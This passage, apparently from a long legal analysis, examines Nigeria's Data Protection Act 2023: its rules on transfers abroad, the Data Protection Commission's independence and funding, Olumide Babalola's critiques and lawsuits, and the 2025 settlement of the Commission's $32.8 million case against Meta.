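ThisDay's *Validity of Proceedings Commenced Before Amendment of Operative Criminal Law* (2025) reports that a trial court has since relied on the part of the ruling that favours prosecutors to hold that an illegal rendition does not invalidate a trial. Kanu, by then convicted, went back to the Supreme Court to challenge the 2023 judgment. allAfrica's *Kanu Approaches Supreme Court to Challenge 'Judgment That Destroyed Justice'* reports that his lawyers argued the justices had revived a terrorism law repealed more than a year earlier. The result of that challenge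 is unclear, but the argument concerns the charges, not the liability of officers.

### Transfers under sections 41 to 43

The Act's rules on sending data abroad, in sections 41 to 43, also follow a European pattern. Babalola writes little about them in his articles, except to complain that the Act does not define a cross-border transfer. The annotated edition he wrote with Balboni may cover them in more detail.

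Section 41 of the Act forbids a Lagos hospital, for example, from storing patient records with a cloud company overseas unless the data will have adequate protection or an exception applies. Protection can come from the other country's law or from a private arrangement. Contractual clauses are promises about the data in the hospital's agreement with the cloud company. Binding corporate rules are policies that every company in a group must follow, so they would help only if the hospital and the cloud company were in the same group. The Act also accepts codes of conduct and certification schemes.

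Protection is adequate under section 42(1) if it upholds principles "substantially similar" to the Act's own. Section 42(2) lists the matters to consider:

- whether people have rights they can enforce, and whether the rule of law prevails
- any agreement between the Commission and the other country's regulator
- public authorities' access to the data
- an effective data protection law
- an independent regulator with adequate powers
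- the country's international commitments

Uwadinma (2025), in *Data Privacy and Consumer Protection in Nigeria's Digital Economy*, criticises the Act for not clearly defining "adequate". That is too harsh, because section 42 lists factors for judging adequacy, although it does not specify how much weight the hospital should give each one. Section 42(3) requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the subject.

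If protection is inadequate, section 43 still allows the hospital to transfer the data when the patient consents after hearing about the risks, or when the transfer is necessary for a contract with the patient, a legal claim, an important public interest or someone's vital interests. The hospital may also transfer the data solely for the patient's benefit if obtaining consent is impracticable and the patient would probably have agreed.

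The Act differs from the GDPR, under which only the European Commission can declare a country's data protection adequate. Under section 42(4), the Nigerian Commission "may" make such a decision, while section 41(2) requires the exporter to record the basis for each transfer and the adequacy of protection. This wording allows an exporter such as a hospital to assess adequacy itself, though the Nigerian Commission may later disagree. A bank with a legal department can manage this assessment and risk more easily than a small clinic.

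Exporters used to have the simpler option of relying on a list of approved countries in the 2020 Implementation Framework for the NDPR, because section 64(2)(f) of the Act initially kept the older instruments in effect. The list's legal status became doubtful when the Commission used article 3(3) of the GAID to stop applying the NDPR. That article does not name the Framework, so an exporter could try to defend the list with Babalola's argument that the NDPR itself survives. That argument would be a poor basis for moving medical records, because the exporter must satisfy section 42 in any case.

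It is unclear whether the Commission has since issued any adequacy decisions of its own. Under section 42(6), exporters cannot treat the lack of a decision as a sign that protection is adequate. Section 42(7) allows the Commission to rely on another jurisdiction's decision if that jurisdiction considered similar factors. The Commission could therefore adopt the EU's conclusions without repeating all the work, but it would have to reconsider them if a European court struck one down.

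### Babalola's 2022 paper on African data flows

Babalola's fullest treatment of transfers, the 2022 paper *Transborder Data Flows (TDF) in Africa*, predates the Act. He argued that unclear and inconsistent laws were making it harder and more expensive to move data within and beyond Africa. He counted 33 African countries with data protection laws or rules requiring local storage. He cited other researchers on the economic damage and gave no estimate of his own for Nigeria.

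Babalola's first complaint was that most laws did not define a transfer. He asked whether the term covered data moving over the internet or between subsidiaries of one company. The EU's highest court had ruled in *Lindqvist* that publishing personal data on a website is not a transfer merely because people in other countries can open the page. Neither the Act nor the GAID's list of definitions answers these questions. The Act partly addresses a related problem, the confusion between transfer and transit, by excluding the "mere transit of data originating outside Nigeria" from its definition of processing.

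The Act does better on adequacy. Babalola had criticised the 2010 ECOWAS treaty for setting no criteria for adequacy and naming no body to decide on it, which left its transfer rules "academic and abstract". Section 42 of the Act provides both. It also lets the Commission approve standard contractual clauses and binding corporate rules, two European tools that he wanted African regulators to adopt.

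His third complaint was that transfer rules differ between African countries, which a single national statute could not fix. He found that Ghana's law had no transfer rule, Kenya's required "appropriate safeguards" without defining them, and Egypt's required official permits. A company working in all three countries would need three procedures. He proposed a binding regional framework or an agreement among several countries, with African Union contract clauses, a common template for corporate rules and closer cooperation between regulators. He also wanted the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights to guarantee privacy explicitly.

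In 2022 only eight countries had ratified the African Union's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data, which needed 15 ratifications to take effect. *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria* puts the number at 15 as of 2024. But ratification does not produce the detailed rules Babalola wanted, since he had also criticised the Convention for leaving out the criteria for authorising transfers.

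Section 43(2) of the Act could slow his regional plan because it requires the National Assembly's approval before Nigeria adopts an international transfer code or certification scheme as a national standard. African Union clauses might need that approval too, if a court treated them as transfer "rules". The Commission could still approve clauses for use in Nigeria under section 42(4), but the overlap between the two powers could lead to a dispute.

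The Act also leaves local storage rules largely in place. In the 2022 paper, Babalola objected to NITDA guidelines that required companies to keep "sovereign data" on Nigerian servers but did not define the term. Section 63 is unlikely to displace those guidelines, because a company that keeps the data in Nigeria complies with both the guidelines and the Act. Section 41(4) allows the Commission to add restrictions for particular categories of data.

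### The case for borrowing

Using the GDPR as a model has practical advantages. Veriv Africa's *Copy-Paste or Craft Anew* argues that foreign investors can reuse the procedures they follow at home, which reduces legal uncertainty and costs. The hospital's cloud provider, for instance, may already have contract clauses written for European customers and need only adapt them. Lawmakers can also learn from problems Europe has faced. Veriv Africa nevertheless warns against copying the GDPR unchanged.

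Babalola objects to borrowing EU rules without adapting them, a milder position than his harshest phrases suggest. He called for "African solutions" in the 2022 paper, yet most of his proposed transfer tools came from the EU, with changes to suit African conditions. He also endorsed the advice of Alex Makulilo, a scholar of African data protection law, that borrowing should follow wide public debate and not be "copy and paste".

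A law that resembles the GDPR should also help Nigeria if it seeks an EU adequacy decision, which would let European companies send data there without further safeguards, but resemblance alone is not enough. Babalola notes that EU assessments of Burkina Faso, Mauritius, Morocco and Tunisia in 2010 were unfavourable. Article 45 of the GDPR requires the European Commission to consider how a country's law works in practice, including public authorities' access to personal data and the independence of the regulator. Nigeria's lack of a dedicated law on police data could therefore count against it.

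## The Commission's independence, funding and settlement with Meta

An EU adequacy assessment would also examine the Commission's independence, which Babalola has doubted since the Act became law. Section 7 provides that the Commission "shall be independent in the performance of its functions". Babalola called this independence "imaginary" because of two other sections. Under section 60, the minister for communications and the digital economy may give the Commission general or policy directives that it must follow. Under section 23, it must send its annual report, audited accounts and budget estimates to the National Assembly through the same minister. He warned that these provisions could let the minister "subdue" the Commission and weaken enforcement, and pointed to past breaches by government agencies.

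### The minister's powers

Section 60 limits the minister's directives to general matters and policy. It also begins "Subject to the provisions of this Act", so section 7 should prevail over a conflicting directive. The minister could tell the Commission to give priority to health records, but the Commission could lawfully refuse an instruction to drop an investigation into a named hospital, which would be neither general nor compatible with section 7. A directive to give all public bodies two years of warnings before any fine would be a harder case, because it would be general in form but would protect every ministry under investigation, including the minister's own.

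A court could review such a directive, but not under section 50, which covers only challenges to the Commission's orders. Someone would have to bring an ordinary judicial review, and would first have to learn of the directive, which the Act does not require the minister to publish. Section 7 and the courts therefore protect adequately against crude interference in a single case, but less well against a policy that suits the government.

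Article 52 of the GDPR is stricter. It requires regulators to act with "complete independence" and forbids their members to seek or take instructions from anybody. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), a case under the GDPR's predecessor, the EU's highest court held that even the risk of political influence over a regulator's decisions was enough to compromise its independence. The reporting rule in section 23 is less of a problem, because Article 59 of the GDPR also requires regulators to send annual reports to the government and parliament, and section 23 does not allow the minister to change or withhold the Commission's report.

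The minister's role in appointments, which Babalola's 2023 review does not mention, is a better reason for concern about the Commission's independence. The president appoints the National Commissioner, who runs the Commission, on the minister's recommendation. The National Commissioner also sits on the seven-member Governing Council. Four of the other members represent two ministries, the Central Bank and a law enforcement agency. Under section 11(2), the president may remove a Council member, again on the minister's recommendation, if satisfied that keeping the member is not in the interest of the Commission or the public. Article 53 of the GDPR allows a member of a data protection authority to be dismissed only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions for the job.

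The Act still improved on the previous arrangement. In 2022 Babalola dismissed the Bureau as a mere department of NITDA. Section 4 of the Act makes the Commission a separate legal body that can own property and sue in its own name.

There is little evidence of how the Commission treats public bodies in practice. In its annual report, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (2025) counted only 42 public-sector returns among the 2,224 compliance audits it broke down by sector, about 2%. That share is consistent with lenient treatment of government agencies, but it does not show that a minister intervened, and public bodies also filed few audits under NITDA. The Commission also reports that in 2025 President Tinubu directed all ministries and agencies to comply with the Act.

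### Licensing compliance firms

Babalola objected to the Commission "licensing" law firms as DPCOs, which gives it power over his own profession. He argued that section 33 conflicts with the Legal Practitioners Act and warned of resistance from the Supreme Court and the profession. The conflict is smaller than he suggests, because section 33 covers monitoring, auditing and reporting on compliance, which non-lawyers can also do. Lawyers don't need a second licence to advise clients on the Act or argue cases under it.

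Section 5(c) allows the Commission to "accredit, license, and register" compliance firms, so it could adopt Babalola's preferred word without an amendment. The change would do little for the firms' independence, because a law firm that needs the Commission's approval for part of its income has a reason not to sue the Commission, whether the approval is called a licence or an accreditation.

### The funding suit

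Babalola took the Commission to court in 2024 to get it more money. Section 19 of the Act requires the Commission to establish a Fund and provides for a start-up grant (a "take-off grant"). One-fifth of the grant should come from the federal government's main account and two-fifths each from NITDA and the Nigerian Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator. Half was due when the Act commenced and the other half one year later.

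Osasómé (2024) reported that Babalola's suit was dated 18 July 2024, about five weeks after the second half fell due. Suit FHC/LF/41/2024, in the Federal High Court at Lafia, named the minister, the National Assembly, the Attorney General, the two contributing agencies and the Commission. According to DNL Legal and Style's *Olumide Babalola Seeks Court Order Compelling FG to Fund Nigeria Data Protection* (2024), Babalola wanted the court to declare that the lack of funding interfered with the right to privacy and to compel the government to release the grant.

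He brought the case as a fundamental rights claim, using the same constitutional argument as in his other privacy suits. According to TheNigeriaLawyer, he said that he had been a victim of data breaches and that, without money, the Commission could not investigate his complaint effectively or provide compensation. He argued that the failure to fund it therefore breached his own right. The supporting affidavit stated that he had also worked for the Commission as a consultant and that its lack of funds had cost him income and professional fees.

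The lost fees were a commercial loss and do little to support a privacy claim. The wording of section 19 was a bigger obstacle, because it sets no minimum for the grant, which is whatever "may be appropriated by the National Assembly", and a judge would hesitate to tell legislators how much to spend. Babalola would have a better case if the Assembly had approved a sum and the agencies had withheld it.

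Section 19 also makes the Commission responsible for establishing the Fund, but Osasómé reports that Babalola asked the court to order the minister to do so. Babalola cited section 60 among his grounds, so he may have wanted the minister to use the power he had criticised a year earlier. The court had not fixed a hearing date when TheNigeriaLawyer reported the suit, and the outcome of the suit is unclear.

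### Revenue and registration

The annual report of the Nigeria Data Protection Commission shows rapid growth in what it calls "compliance revenue".

| Year | Compliance revenue | Investigations | DPCOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ₦94.4 million | 117 | 138 |
| 2023 | ₦325 million | 177 | 163 |
| 2024 | ₦1.5 billion | 213 | 246 |
| 2025 | ₦4.99 billion | 146 | 306 |

Revenue more than tripled in 2025, partly because of inflation, while the number of investigations fell by almost a third. The figures suggest that the Commission had more money in 2025 than when Babalola sued, but they do not show whether the government paid the start-up grant. Section 19 lists fees, levies and penalties separately from the grant, so the Commission could collect billions of naira from companies without receiving any grant money. The figures also do not explain the fall in investigations, since a few complex cases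 can take more work than many simple ones.

A regulator that keeps its fees may be tempted to make more organisations pay them, and two Federal High Court rulings have tested the Commission's power to do this. In *Ijege v NDPC* (November 2024), the court struck down parts of its registration notice. Templars' *Federal High Court Nullifies Parts of the Nigeria Data Protection Commission’s Guidance* (2024) says these parts covered anyone with certain duties of confidentiality, and vendors working for large data users, although section 65 mentions neither group. Most of the notice survived. In *Harunna v NDPC* (2026), the court refused to exempt point-of-sale agents, who handle card payments and cash withdrawals. According to ITEdgeNews' *Court Backs NDPC, Strengthens Nigeria’s Data Protection and Privacy Framework*, the judge upheld the Commission's power to register organisations in the "Ordinary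 High Level" class. This is compatible with *Ijege*, which rejected only particular criteria for registration.

### The case against Meta

The Commission's best-known case followed a petition from a civil society group, which Platform Times' *Judge Adopts Confidential Agreement* identifies as the Personal Data Protection Awareness Initiative. In September 2023 the Commission began investigating how Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, used the data of more than 60 million people in Nigeria. One of the main issues was behavioural advertising, in which a company uses people's online activity to choose the adverts they see.

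On 18 February 2025 the Commission issued its Final Orders. It found that Meta had not obtained specific consent for behavioural advertising and demanded a "remedial fee" of US$32.8 million. Channels TV (2025) reported that the Commission also imposed eight corrective orders.

Meta challenged the orders in the Federal High Court in Abuja and suggested that it might close its services in Nigeria. On 4 March, Justice James Omotosho declined to suspend the orders before hearing both sides. Meta filed its main application on 19 March, arguing that the Commission had denied it a fair hearing. The Commission replied that the court lacked jurisdiction.

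On 3 October, when the judge was due to rule, the two sides told him they were close to a settlement. They signed it on 30 October, and on 3 November he entered it as a consent judgment, which gives an agreement the force of a court judgment. The only reason he gives in The Guardian Nigeria's *Nigeria, Meta settle $32.8m data privacy fine out of court* (2025) is that all parties had agreed to the terms. He did not decide whether Meta had broken the law or whether the Commission had treated it fairly.

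The fullest account of the terms is allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026), which republishes a Premium Times investigation based on certified copies. The table compares the main orders with the terms that replaced them.

| Subject | Final Orders | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural advertising | Seek express and specific consent immediately | Rely on an appropriate lawful basis |
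| Impact assessment | Assess the effect of Meta's algorithms on human rights and democracy | Meet the Act's requirements |
| Transfers abroad | Stop unless the Commission approves | Provide safeguards |
| People who do not use Meta's services | Stop collecting their data from users | No specific term |
| Public education | Link to videos about the dangers of unlawful data use | No specific term |
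| Money | Pay $32.8 million | Pay the Commission's lawyers |

Meta admitted no wrongdoing. PPC Land reported that Meta had settled for $32.8 million, but the terms quoted in that article include no such payment. Premium Times found that Meta paid no fine. It also reported that the Commission and the government did not disclose the details, but anyone could read them by mid-December 2025, when DNL Legal and Style's *CTC of Judgment Adopting Terms of Settlement Between NDPC and Meta* offered a certified copy for download.

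In *META and NDPC’S Consent Judgment*, Babalola concluded that the Commission had thrown away two years of work. Clause 9.2 of the settlement set aside the Final Orders and discharged Meta from all claims, debts and obligations. He was right that this left no official way to collect the fee.

He also thought clause 9.2 contradicted clause 8, which sets out Meta's obligations. A court could probably reconcile them, because the release concerns the old dispute and judges do not usually read a settlement as cancelling its own promises. A more serious weakness is that Meta promised little. It agreed to use "best endeavours" to improve its safeguards, taking account of duties that the Act already imposed, as a data protection lawyer quoted by allAfrica noted.

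### Criminal liability and redress

Babalola argued that Meta had committed a crime under section 49 by disobeying the Commission, and that the settlement allowed the company to escape liability. But section 49 covers only compliance orders under section 47, such as an order to stop processing data. The power to demand a remedial fee comes from section 48, so failing to pay it was not an offence under section 49.

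The orders to stop certain transfers and to stop collecting non-users' data look more like section 47 orders. If Meta ignored them between February and October, it may have committed an offence. However, Meta had applied for judicial review one day before the 30-day limit in section 50 expired, and there is no sign that any court found it had disobeyed an order. A prosecutor who was not a party to the settlement might still be able to charge Meta, but would have difficulty justifying a charge over orders the Commission had withdrawn.

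Babalola's claim that "victims remain without redress" is also too strong. The settlement binds Meta and the Commission, so Facebook users can still sue under section 51 of the Act or under the Constitution. But they lost the chance of the Commission ordering compensation in this case, and they can no longer cite its orders as an official decision in force against Meta.

Babalola soon helped show that victims could still win in court. His application on behalf of five individuals and a rights organisation of which he is a trustee was dated 21 December 2025, and the High Court of Lagos State ruled in their favour on 25 September 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* that the judge rejected Meta's argument that its terms of service made advertising profiles necessary for a contract. The judge also found that Meta had unlawfully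 transferred data abroad. The court's conclusions on advertising and transfers were similar to those the Commission had set aside.

The applicants asked for $200 million and received the naira equivalent of $100,000. The judge also gave Meta eight weeks to file an affidavit showing that its Nigerian operations complied with the Act. It is unclear whether Meta has obeyed the ruling or appealed.

Other claimants may find it harder to win. Three days after the Lagos ruling, Agbo (2026) reported in *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Imo* that another woman had lost for lack of evidence. Users can see little of how Meta handles their data, but the Commission had investigated the company for 17 months. Its findings might have helped the claimant in Imo, so Babalola was right that the settlement could damage victims' prospects, although it did not remove their right to sue.

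### Data sovereignty

Babalola also thought the settlement undermined data sovereignty, the principle that Nigerian law and oversight govern data generated in Nigeria. The Act still applies to Meta, as the Lagos ruling confirms. The settlement lets the Commission continue its statutory duties provided it does not enforce the Final Orders or start new proceedings over the same "Matters".

Meta still sells targeted advertising, and whether the Commission can investigate its current practices depends on what "Matters" means in the settlement. If it means only the 2025 lawsuit, the Commission can. allAfrica describes the definition as referring to the suit, which supports this narrower reading. A broader reading would stop the Commission from acting on the practices that led to the Final Orders. Meta might struggle to enforce a promise that broad, because a regulator cannot ordinarily give up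 its statutory duties by contract.

Babalola's concern about bargaining power is more persuasive. The Commission withdrew detailed orders after Meta had threatened to leave, and he pointed out that other organisations had paid their fines. Another multinational could reasonably conclude that a court challenge is worth trying. But the Commission lost little by conceding the order against transfers without its approval. That order was open to challenge, because section 41 allows exporters to rely on other safeguards.

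Neither Babalola's article nor the Premium Times investigation suggests that the minister ordered the settlement. The settlement is therefore evidence about the Commission's willingness to confront a large company, not about the political control Babalola warned of in 2023.

### Restorative enforcement

The Commission defends its decision to settle as part of a wider policy. Its spokesman, Itunu Dosekun, said in comments published by allAfrica that it wanted "to promote businesses, not to spoil businesses" while making them respect privacy. He said that correcting breaches and raising awareness mattered as well as fines, and that Meta and the Commission had published privacy material together on Meta's platforms.

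In its annual report, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission calls this approach "restorative rather than punitive" and cites four provisions of the Act in support:

- section 46(7), which allows it to make representations to one party on behalf of the other
- section 47(2), on warnings and compliance orders
- section 48(2)(d), on remedial fees
- section 48(6), on the factors it must consider when choosing a sanction

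These provisions permit a restorative approach but do not require one. Section 48(2)(d) allows "a penalty or remedial fee", with no stated preference between them. Disobeying an order under section 47 can lead to prison. The factors in section 48(6), which include the number of people affected, can justify a severe sanction as well as a lenient one. In Meta's case, more than 60 million people were affected.

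The Commission's list also omits two powers that could do more to repair the harm. Section 48(2) allows the Commission to order a company to compensate victims and to account for its profits from a violation. The reported terms of the Meta settlement include neither remedy.

There was still a reasonable case for settling. If Meta had won its fair-hearing argument, the Commission could have lost the fee and the corrective orders anyway, and set an unfavourable precedent. This is a better defence than Dosekun's appeal to awareness campaigns, which are a poor substitute for specific orders about how Meta uses data.

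In June 2026 the Commission announced a two-year programme of research, public awareness campaigns and training for data protection officers and DPCOs. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports the Commission as saying that Meta had agreed to support the programme as part of the settlement. Babalola's article and the Premium Times investigation do not mention this commitment, although the settlement refers more vaguely to "specific remedial considerations" from Meta.

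The Commission insisted that the settlement does not limit its statutory powers. Section 21 of the Act allows the Commission to accept gifts if their conditions are consistent with its functions. Even so, Meta is now supporting a programme run by the Commission, which must decide whether to investigate Meta again.
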